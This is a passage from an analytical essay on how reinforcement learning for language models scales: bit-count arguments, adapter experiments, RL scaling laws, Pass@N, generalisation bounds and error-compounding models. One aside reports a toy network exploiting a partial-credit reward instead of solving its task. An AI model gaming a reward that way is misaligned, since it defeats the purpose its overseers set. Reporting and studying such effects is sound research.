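| 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 20 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points if response length is constant but only 5 if it grows, which halves the slope. The slope falls slightly less with R1's figures, because its responses started at 500 tokens rather than zero. Going from 1,000 steps to 8,000 would have taken about 37 times the compute instead of 64 times, which makes the slope about 58% of its constant-length value.

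The commenter agreed with Ord's calculation and generalised it. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power k, each gain takes k + 1 times as many tenfold increases in compute as it would at constant length. Linear growth means k = 1 and a factor of 2. Ord estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute takes a million times the RL compute, which is a factor of 3 because a million is 100 cubed. For length alone to produce that factor, rollouts would have to grow with the square of the number of steps, much faster than R1's did. The commenter guessed a factor of 1.5 to 2, which would mean 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute.

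Ord conceded most of the point. He said he had meant to draw a qualitative connection between two large effects, and he agreed that the theory "doesn't seem to be quite the right shape" to explain the poor scaling. He maintained that longer rollouts could explain part of it. He calculated that they could explain all of the difference if inference compute scales as well as pre-training compute does, but that condition contradicts an estimate in his essay, and he warned that the calculation rested on some large assumptions. The November 2025 version in Oxford University's archive still has the original sentence about information inefficiency, without this qualification.

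The calculation also counts the extra compute that longer rollouts use but not their benefits. Ord himself argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from enabling models to use longer chains of reasoning. The commenter suggested that developers could improve the slope by controlling rollout length, but cutting reasoning that the model needs would forfeit some of that benefit.

For a forecaster, growth in the compute needed per verdict matters much more than the headline ratio of a million, because the measured trends already include any constant inefficiency. Continued growth would affect future gains, and METR's trend gives some idea of how fast the compute per verdict might rise. The time horizon has been growing about sevenfold a year, while training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold. If rollouts lengthened in proportion to the horizon, and RL's share of compute and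 the size of the models stayed constant, developers would get 14% to 43% fewer verdicts each year.

They could avoid that decline for a while by giving RL a larger share of compute, or for longer by training models to use fewer tokens per task. They could also train mainly on short tasks, if the skills carry over to long ones. Information theory can't establish whether the skills carry over, so forecasters need experiments.

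## The experimental evidence: what reinforcement learning runs show

If a model learns at most 1 bit from each rollout, as Ord argued for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, then everything it learns from an RL run should fit into a very small change to its parameters. John Schulman and his colleagues tested this in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) by limiting how many numbers the training could adjust.

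### Training with a small adapter

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small addition to a model, called an adapter, and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A typical layer of a language model contains a grid of perhaps 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or 16.8 million, and full training can change all of them. The smallest adapter, of rank 1, has one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. The amount added to each entry in the grid is the product of one number from the column and one from the row. An adapter of rank 8 uses eight such column-row pairs.

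Schulman's team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct answers. With the best learning rate for each method, a rank-1 adapter did as well as full training, within the noise of the experiment. When the team repeated the comparison with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and a larger, harder set of problems, adapters and full training again produced almost identical gains, including on AIME problems outside the training set. Both methods also led the model to write longer reasoning and check its work.

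The run on the MATH problem set used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter can store about 6 million bits.

When the team trained on worked examples instead of using RL, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Supervised training used up the small adapters' capacity while RL did not, as the bit count predicts.

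The experiment doesn't establish exactly how many bits RL supplied, because the adapter had room for almost 19 bits per rollout. Thinking Machines Lab also cautions that the limit of about 1 bit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which make a rollout more or less likely according to its reward.

The bit count also bears on how many attempts RL needs. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, the blogger bledden tested this by training a toy network to output one secret number between 1 and N.

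| Possible numbers (N) | Episodes needed when shown the answer | Episodes needed with a pass-or-fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 |

Guessing at random without remembering failures would take N attempts on average, and the network did slightly worse than that. In a third version, the network got partial credit for a guess near the target. That reward can carry more bits, but the network needed 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and never succeeded within 10,000 for larger values of N. bledden thinks it learned to collect the partial credit instead of finding the number. A version with real language models failed to converge in 117 of 120 runs, so the result applies only to the toy experiment.

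### Reasoning with 13 parameters

A rank-1 adapter was far larger than the bit count required. To find out how much smaller an adapter could be, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues designed one that can shrink to a single trained number (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026). For each layer, their method builds a few fixed patterns of change from the layer's existing structure and some random numbers. Training adjusts only the strength of each pattern, and many layers can share the same strengths.

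Researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Adjusting 13 numbers raised its score from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same as the phrase "check each step of working" in plain text.

Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million parameters.

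The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks. In a table of results from training on harder problems, the paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from an earlier study. From that starting score, reaching 91% is a gain of only about 3 points. Differences in prompts or marking might explain why the two starting scores differ. The harder tests in the same table are better evidence because the untrained model had more room to improve on them.

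| Parameters trained | GSM8K score | Average over six mathematics tests | Share of the gain from full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% | 100% |

These results support the bit count, since RL needed very little capacity, as the theory predicts. They also confirm that a few bits can bring a large gain, because an update of 208 bits produced two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

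The supply of bits was not the main constraint. In the GSM8K run, Morris and colleagues used 7,500 problems, with four rollouts per problem in each of three passes. The resulting 90,000 verdicts could carry over 400 times as much information as the 13 parameters could hold. Much of that potential information was therefore redundant or unnecessary for the improvement. However, the experiment doesn't show that the training could have used far fewer rollouts, which are what developers pay for.

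Thirteen parameters can't store a course's worth of mathematics, so the model must already have known most of what it needed. The paper suggests that training only had to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Two other findings fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved.

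All of these tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say the results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

### A scaling law for RL

The adapter experiments show that RL can work with few bits. They don't show how much further performance rises when developers spend more on it. The largest public study of that question is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) Their formula for the pass rate is

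R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the average pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The team set aside 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate on those 1,000 problems, with 16 rollouts for each. They ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and less regularly.

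Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, which gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909, and the second half of the run followed the prediction closely. A power law, the usual form for pre-training, fitted to the same first half would have put the ceiling at 100% instead of 64.5%.

The constants also show how demanding this test was.

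| GPU-hours | Share of the total possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The model had made 93% of its gain before the prediction began. The formula predicted a further rise of at most 3 percentage points, and the team's margin of error for the ceiling is 2 points. The run is good evidence that the curve flattens, but a nearly flat line is easier to forecast than a steep rise. In the team's standard shorter runs, where they fitted the curve to 8,000 hours and extended it to 16,000, the model had also made about 90% of its gain before the prediction began.

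The law also applies only when training remains stable. The team's first recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts hit the length limit before finishing. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, combined existing techniques that avoided such problems.

### What moves the ceiling

The formula describes one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues added compute by going through the same problems repeatedly, so their curve doesn't show what would happen if a developer also kept adding new problems. When they changed other parts of the set-up, the ceiling often moved.

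- **Model size.** A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.
- **Rollout length.** Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but the model needed more than four times the compute to make half of its gain.
- **Numerical precision.** In an early version of the recipe, more exact arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

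Longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the pass rate the model could eventually reach. This result confirms that Ord's calculation of the slope left out something important.

Citing the bitter lesson, the team also reports that methods which look better with little compute can do worse with more. Smaller training batches, for example, performed better at first and then fell behind. A developer who chose between recipes from short runs alone could easily pick the wrong one, although fitting the curve can reveal the mistake before the longer run.

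### How far the curves can be trusted

Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on problems from the same collection as the training problems. In October 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported a broader test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

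The predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all the benchmarks, but much less so for coding and planning. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to a straight line on the logarithmic chart, while those of the model trained on both subjects levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

The Berkeley team also derived both curves, as close approximations over a limited range, from a simplified theory in which RL shifts a model's preferences among existing strategies. If there is only one training problem and the model's ability to carry out each strategy is fixed, the error stays below 1% as long as the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises by no more than 30 percentage points. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence for either curve. Yet companies sometimes report only the straight part. For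 example, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps.

The second study from October 2026 extends much further, but it concerns game-playing programs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They first tried to extrapolate the average game score, but their predictions were poor because a program can improve steadily for some time before it reaches the next large reward.

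They then used Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by whom they beat. Two programs played the same levels, and the one with the higher score on a level won that level. The ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A law fitted to runs of up to 10^17 operations predicted the best rating at ten times that compute well. At 100 times, it predicted ratings about 80 points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning.

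The error at the highest compute may mean that progress is slowing. In Craftax, the law predicts a gain of 224 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the program of the recommended size gained only 123 between the last two budgets. One increase in one game is too little to establish a new trend. The final run still scored 54% of the maximum, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, although it used far more game experience.

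Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argue that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary RL environments, using Craftax as their example. As compute grew, a larger network did better than a smaller one, then worse, then better again. They think this happened because the program first learned to fight enemies, then learned to earn more by entering a dungeon. It gave up fighting, so it could reuse capacity it already had. The smaller network then gained because it could play more games with the same compute. The overall trend looked smooth only because the chart covered a much wider range.

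A language model trained on several tasks with competing rewards could have a similar problem. That is a reason to expect occasional irregularities, but it doesn't imply that the gains will stop.

### Ord's estimate of the slope

Ord used much less data to reach a more general conclusion. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compared charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, which plotted performance against RL compute and inference compute, both on logarithmic scales. He concluded that RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to produce the gain that came from 100 times as much inference compute.

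RL needed four tenfold increases in compute (10,000 times) to match the gain from two for inference (100 times), so its line was half as steep. Ord then assumed that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times as much pre-training compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take six rather than three, or a million times as much RL compute, to match that gain from pre-training.

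Epoch AI, which considers these data thin, also pointed out in its February 2026 reply that better algorithms can change the slope. Experiments by Khatri's team support this. When the team replaced its preferred training formula with an older one, the ceiling stayed almost unchanged but B fell from 2.01 to 1.77, so the model approached the ceiling more slowly. A slope from OpenAI's early charts therefore describes the methods OpenAI used then, which developers have had two years to improve.

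Another difficulty for Ord's estimate is that their S-curve has no single slope. In the 100,000-GPU-hour run, increasing compute from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours produced 72% of the total gain. By the same formula, going from 50,000 to 500,000 would produce only another 7%. The slope of a straight-line estimate therefore depends on which part of the curve the chart covers.

On a fixed model and set of problems, the returns to more RL compute eventually become even worse than Ord's straight line implies. Developers can keep making progress if they keep raising the performance ceiling with larger base models, longer rollouts, more problems and better recipes. A forecast for RL therefore depends largely on how quickly those will improve, and no published curve combines them into one law.

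Ord is also right that RL started from a low base. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. If a developer started from R1-Zero's share and kept pre-training the same, the second tenfold increase in RL compute would already multiply total training compute by about 3.5.

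### Does RL add abilities?

The ceiling would be easier to predict if researchers knew whether RL can teach a model new abilities. Some think RL only makes a model more likely to use abilities it gained in pre-training, while others think long enough training can produce new ones.

Researchers usually test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

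1 − (1 − p)^N

If RL only makes existing abilities easier to use, the base model should catch up with the trained model when both get many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models solved more problems with many.

The result depends heavily on problems that a model almost never solves. Suppose a test contains just two problems.

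| | Chance of solving the first | Chance of solving the second | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 50% | 0.5% | 25% | 99.7% |
| A after RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Base model B | 50% | 0.01% | 25% | 55% |
| B after RL | 95% | 1% | 48% | 100% |

Both models improve by nearly the same amount when they get one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, model A seems to have lost an ability and model B to have gained one. But before RL, B could already solve the second problem once in every 10,000 attempts, so a higher Pass@1024 doesn't prove that B learned anything new.

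The Berkeley team found both patterns in real models. On mathematics problems, RL usually raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On one set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone moved Pass@1024 in the opposite direction from training on a mixture of mathematics and code. Neither view of RL predicts all of these results from the training method alone.

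Pass@1024 can also reward guessing on mathematics contests. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. As *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes, Wen and colleagues showed in 2026 that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change which model appears to solve more problems. Some of the apparent lead of base models may therefore come from lucky answers.

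The Berkeley team also compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions, sampling 16 responses per question from each model. They used a language model to extract the strategy from each response, then grouped the strategies. RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's responses to the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 responses, while the trained model used binary search, which is faster, in 11.

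This is suggestive, but a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. The change in the programming example was clearly large and useful, but the base model may have been able to use binary search there too.

The strongest evidence that RL can add new abilities comes from longer training. ProRL (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, it reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The 13-parameter result is evidence against new abilities, since so small an update must rely on what the model already contains. But it shows only that RL can achieve much of its usual gain in mathematics without adding knowledge, and a longer run on different tasks might still add some.

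The Berkeley team proves that shifting a model's preferences among existing strategies can either raise or lower Pass@N. Their proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it shows that RL could produce these results without creating new strategies, but it can't show that RL never creates new ones.

Forecasters may not need to fully settle whether RL creates new abilities. A user who asks a model to fix a program wants it to succeed on the first attempt, so a method that raises its chance from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10 is very valuable whether or not the ability is new. The question matters more for tasks on which the base model's chance of success is effectively zero. If RL can't help with those, progress on them will depend on pre-training or on easier tasks that lead up to them.

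After identical mathematics training, the Qwen and Gemma models in the Berkeley experiments changed in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. This fits Ord's expectation that gains in one field will not reliably extend to others, but the occasional improvements suggest that RL can also help with tasks developers did not train for.

### Few bits, all aimed at the task

In July 2026 Beren Millidge suggested that RL succeeds despite supplying few bits of information because all of those bits are relevant to the task. Ord and Patel had already conceded that a bit from RL might be worth more than a bit from pre-training.

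Morris and colleagues had described how this might work. A worked solution contains the method along with many incidental choices of wording and layout. Supervised training pushes the model to learn all of it, because nothing in the text marks which parts matter. In RL, habits that help the model succeed appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. Over many rollouts, adjustments that favour those habits add up, while those for irrelevant details tend to cancel out.

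The adapter studies confirm the part of this account that says updates with very little capacity can produce most of RL's gains, at least in mathematics and for models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The claim that RL's bits are better targeted has weaker support. It rests mainly on the comparison in which RL reached 91% with 13 parameters and supervised training reached 83%. But the supervised runs used solutions the model had not written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if the model learned from its own. A fairer test would train the same small adapter on the model's own correct solutions, which would separate the effect of the reward from that of unfamiliar wording.

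Nobody has published a comparable test on the long tasks that worry Ord. The rollouts in these scaling studies of language models were at most about 32,000 tokens long, while he estimated a million for such tasks. The reward for a rollout of that length may still measure success at the task, but training has to determine which of the million tokens deserve credit. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work training on tasks with many rounds of action, which are the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

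## Three other theoretical limits and what experiments did to them

Experiments have not yet settled whether Ord's argument predicts the progress of RL on long tasks, because such training is too recent. Researchers have had longer to test three other theoretical arguments about neural networks. According to these arguments, very large networks would fit their training data too closely, long outputs would almost always go wrong, and models could gain nothing from text they had generated. The mathematics behind each argument is correct, so where a forecast failed, a bridging premise was wrong.

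### The overfitting forecast

Statistical learning theory gives upper limits, called generalisation bounds, on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on the ones it trained on. In the simplest case, a training method chooses from a list of M possible models, using m examples drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

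The true error is the error rate on new examples from the same source. The penalty grows with M because a longer list offers more chances to fit the training examples by luck.

A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings. If it trains on 50,000 images, the penalty is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information, and researchers call it vacuous.

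More general bounds replace the length of the list with its capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary data. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a set of models has a guarantee of this kind if and only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower. Capacity can differ greatly from the number of parameters. For example, a family of sine waves with one adjustable frequency has an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can fit any labelling of suitably placed points. In neural networks, however, capacity grows with the number of parameters.

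Statisticians used this theory to forecast that as a model grows, its error on new data will first fall, because the model can represent more of the real pattern, and then rise as it starts to fit noise. A network with many more parameters than training examples should therefore do badly.

### Random labels and double descent

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with the correct labels and once with random ones. These are their results without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting.

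| Network | Parameters | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | Correct | 100% | 86% |
| Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 10% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | Correct | 100% | 76% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | Random | 99.8% | 10% |
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 1.21 million | Correct | 100% | 51% |
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 1.21 million | Random | 99.3% | 11% |

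Inception had 33 parameters for every training image, yet when trained on correct labels it classified 86% of new images correctly. Standard techniques for preventing overfitting raised this to only 89%.

The network fitted 50,000 random labels, which a set of models with low capacity could not have done. This rules out the explanation that its effective capacity was low because training could reach only a small share of the possible settings. The network, its size and the training method were the same in both Inception runs, so no bound based only on those can distinguish an error rate of 14% from one of 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that an informative bound must also use something about the data, the training algorithm or the trained network.

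Three years later, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as they enlarged a model, its error on new data fell and then rose, as in the statisticians' curve, but fell again once the model was larger than it needed to be to fit the training data perfectly. They called this double descent. A common explanation is that a model just large enough to fit every example, including mistakes, can do so in almost only one way, whereas a larger model can do so in many ways and training tends to find a smoother one. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with an image network trained on CIFAR-10 after researchers made 15% of the labels wrong.

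Double descent matters less for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale, possibly because common training practices, such as stopping before a model overfits, prevent it. In those studies, larger models have lower loss.

### Why the theorems survived

None of these results contradicts the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the theorems guarantee good generalisation when capacity is low, a condition these networks don't meet. The guarantees also cover every possible source of data, including the worst, so a network without a guarantee can still do well on photographs, which are far from the worst case. The forecast wrongly assumed that a method without a guarantee would probably fail.

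Why large networks generalise is less clear. In linear regression, the usual training algorithm provably finds the solution with the smallest parameters among those that fit the data perfectly. Many researchers think it similarly tends to find simple solutions in neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good generalisation. Simplicity measured by description length also depends on the language used, because a model's description can be short in one language and long in another.

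### Bounds that cover large networks

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that suitable theorems have existed for decades. Instead of counting every possible model equally, a researcher can assign each model h a probability P(h) before seeing the data. For an error rate, the bound becomes

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

If P assigns higher probability to models that compress well, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where C is the size of the compressed model in bits. The penalty then depends on the compressed size of the trained model, not on how many other models the network could represent.

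This bound can distinguish Zhang's two cases. Suppose a network trained on 50,000 correctly labelled images can be compressed to 1,000 bytes and still classify them all correctly. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 24 percentage points, so the bound guarantees at least 76% accuracy on new images. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per label, or about 21,000 bytes in total. Its penalty is at least 107 points, so the bound guarantees nothing about its accuracy on new images.

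Wilson's bound partly addresses the objection about description languages. The bound holds for any code the researcher chooses in advance, and a badly chosen code only makes it looser. But it doesn't explain why networks trained on real data compress so well.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derived a bound on the cross-entropy loss of language models. In its typical example, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter after compression. The model's loss on new tokens can exceed its training loss of about 2 nats by at most 1.8 nats. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative. On the Pythia models, which start at 70 million parameters, the bound became tighter as the models grew, even though the number of parameters per training token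 stayed the same.

That is progress, but 1.8 nats is a wide margin for forecasting, since it is nearly as large as the training loss. The bound also applies only to predicting single tokens in existing text, not to the quality of text that a model writes.

The same analysis gives a rough upper estimate of how much information a model absorbs in pre-training from how its loss falls. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the fitted curve gives about 60 billion bits, or 0.3 bits per token, which is a tenth of Ord's estimate.

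### A guarantee for reinforcement learning

In July 2026 Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this approach to outcome-based RL. With m training problems and n attempts at each, the true pass rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured pass rate minus

(1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

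Here C is the compressed size of the change that training made to the model. The base model doesn't count towards C because it exists before training begins. With 456,285 mathematics problems, 64 attempts at each and a change of 1,000 bytes, the penalty is about 9 points.

The difficulty was to make the change that small. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary from the laboratory that sponsored the work, explains that even a rank-1 LoRA adapter is more than 500 times too large. Zhu and colleagues therefore used three steps:

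1. They trained a teacher model with RL and an ordinary adapter.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher, using the tiny adapters with which Morris and colleagues had trained 13 parameters.
3. They rounded each number in the student's adapter to one of five values.

The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The team applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In these fields the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and 6–11% below the student's.

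Ord treats the small number of bits in RL as a limit on what a model can learn. In this result, it is also the reason for the guarantee, because a change of 1,000 bytes leaves little room for memorising hundreds of thousands of problems. At least some of what RL teaches must therefore apply to problems the model has not trained on.

However, the bound covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems, so it doesn't address Ord's concern that gains will not extend to other kinds of task. It also applies to a specially compressed student with 4 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown such compression to work for much larger models. The proof also requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. Some of the mathematics problems came from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so its pre-training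 may have included them. If so, the guarantee would not strictly hold.

### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

In talks from 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models were "doomed" because they produce one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that no later token can bring it back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

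(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 times. To get half of its 10,000-token answers right, a model would need a per-token error rate below one in 14,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be solved without a major redesign.

The formula follows from its assumptions, but it treats every token on every task as equally risky. Suppose e is 0.0001 on half of all tasks and 0.0019 on the other half. The average is still 0.001, but 18% of 10,000-token answers are correct, about 4,000 times as many as when e is 0.001 on every task. Nearly all the correct answers come from the easier half. Risk also varies within an answer, since many tokens could be replaced by a synonym without harm, while a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

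The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Suppose a model that has made an error has a probability c of correcting it at each later token. In a long answer, the probability that the model is on the right track at the end is then about c/(c + e), whatever the length. With e = 0.001 and c = 0.01, that is 91%. The last column of the table assumes that one error in a hundred cannot be corrected.

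| Length in tokens | No repair | Repair | Repair, except for 1 error in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 91% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 91% | 37% |

Reasoning models provided a test of LeCun's argument. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 70% of the 2025 AIME problems with about 12,000 tokens each, and that its May 2025 update solved 87.5% with about 23,000. This comparison alone doesn't refute LeCun, because the update could have had a lower error rate. By his formula, e would have had to fall from one in 34,000 to one in 172,000. The charts Ord used for OpenAI's reasoning models are stronger evidence, because they show the same model becoming more accurate with more inference compute. If errors were permanent and equally likely at every token, longer reasoning would have made the model less accurate.

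These models still produce one token at a time, so developers didn't need the redesign LeCun had in mind. They trained models to check their work, and training that scores only the final answer doesn't penalise a false start. The premise that errors can't be repaired was therefore wrong for reasoning in text. It is more plausible for an agent that acts in the world, which can't take back an email and can't always restore a deleted file. As the last column shows, even a few irreparable errors eventually bring back LeCun's exponential decline, but only in much longer outputs.

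### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord applied a related formula to whole tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Measuring length in human working time, as METR does, he proposed that an agent faces the same risk of failure in each successive minute of a task. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. If it is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

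0.5^(t/h)

Unlike LeCun's argument, this model allows for repair, because the hazard counts only failures from which the agent doesn't recover. The success rate is 80% when t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. It predicts that the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

METR's original estimates for three models give lower ratios.

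| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The ratio falls from one row to the next, but three models with wide margins of error can't establish a trend, and METR's long-run trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. All three ratios are still below 0.32, so the models failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, given how well they did on long ones.

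This could mean that the hazard falls as an agent gets further into a task, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. But the same pattern would appear if every task had a constant hazard and some tasks were harder than others. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all tasks, the 80% horizon is 40 minutes and the 50% horizon is about three hours, a ratio of 0.22.

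METR's repeated attempts show that tasks do differ in this way. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 7% of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It did so on about a third of them. This contradicts the premise that one hazard applies to all tasks, but the premise that the hazard is constant within a task has not been clearly tested.

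The difference matters for forecasts of reliability. If horizons double every four months, a constant hazard implies that models will go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length in about six and a half months. With Opus 4.5's ratio, that takes nearly 14 months. For very long tasks the error goes the other way, and the constant-hazard model predicts far fewer successes. On a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard succeeds 0.4% of the time, while the curve METR fitted for Opus 4.5 gives about 23%. Neither figure is reliable, because that length is beyond the range METR could measure well.

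### Can a model learn from its own output?

The third argument starts from a theorem called the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits that X reveals about W. If someone produces Y from X without any further access to W, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, and a witness reports it correctly nine times in ten. The report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. A second person hears only the report and repeats it correctly nine times in ten. This second version is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. No analysis of the first report can carry more than 0.53 bits about the toss.

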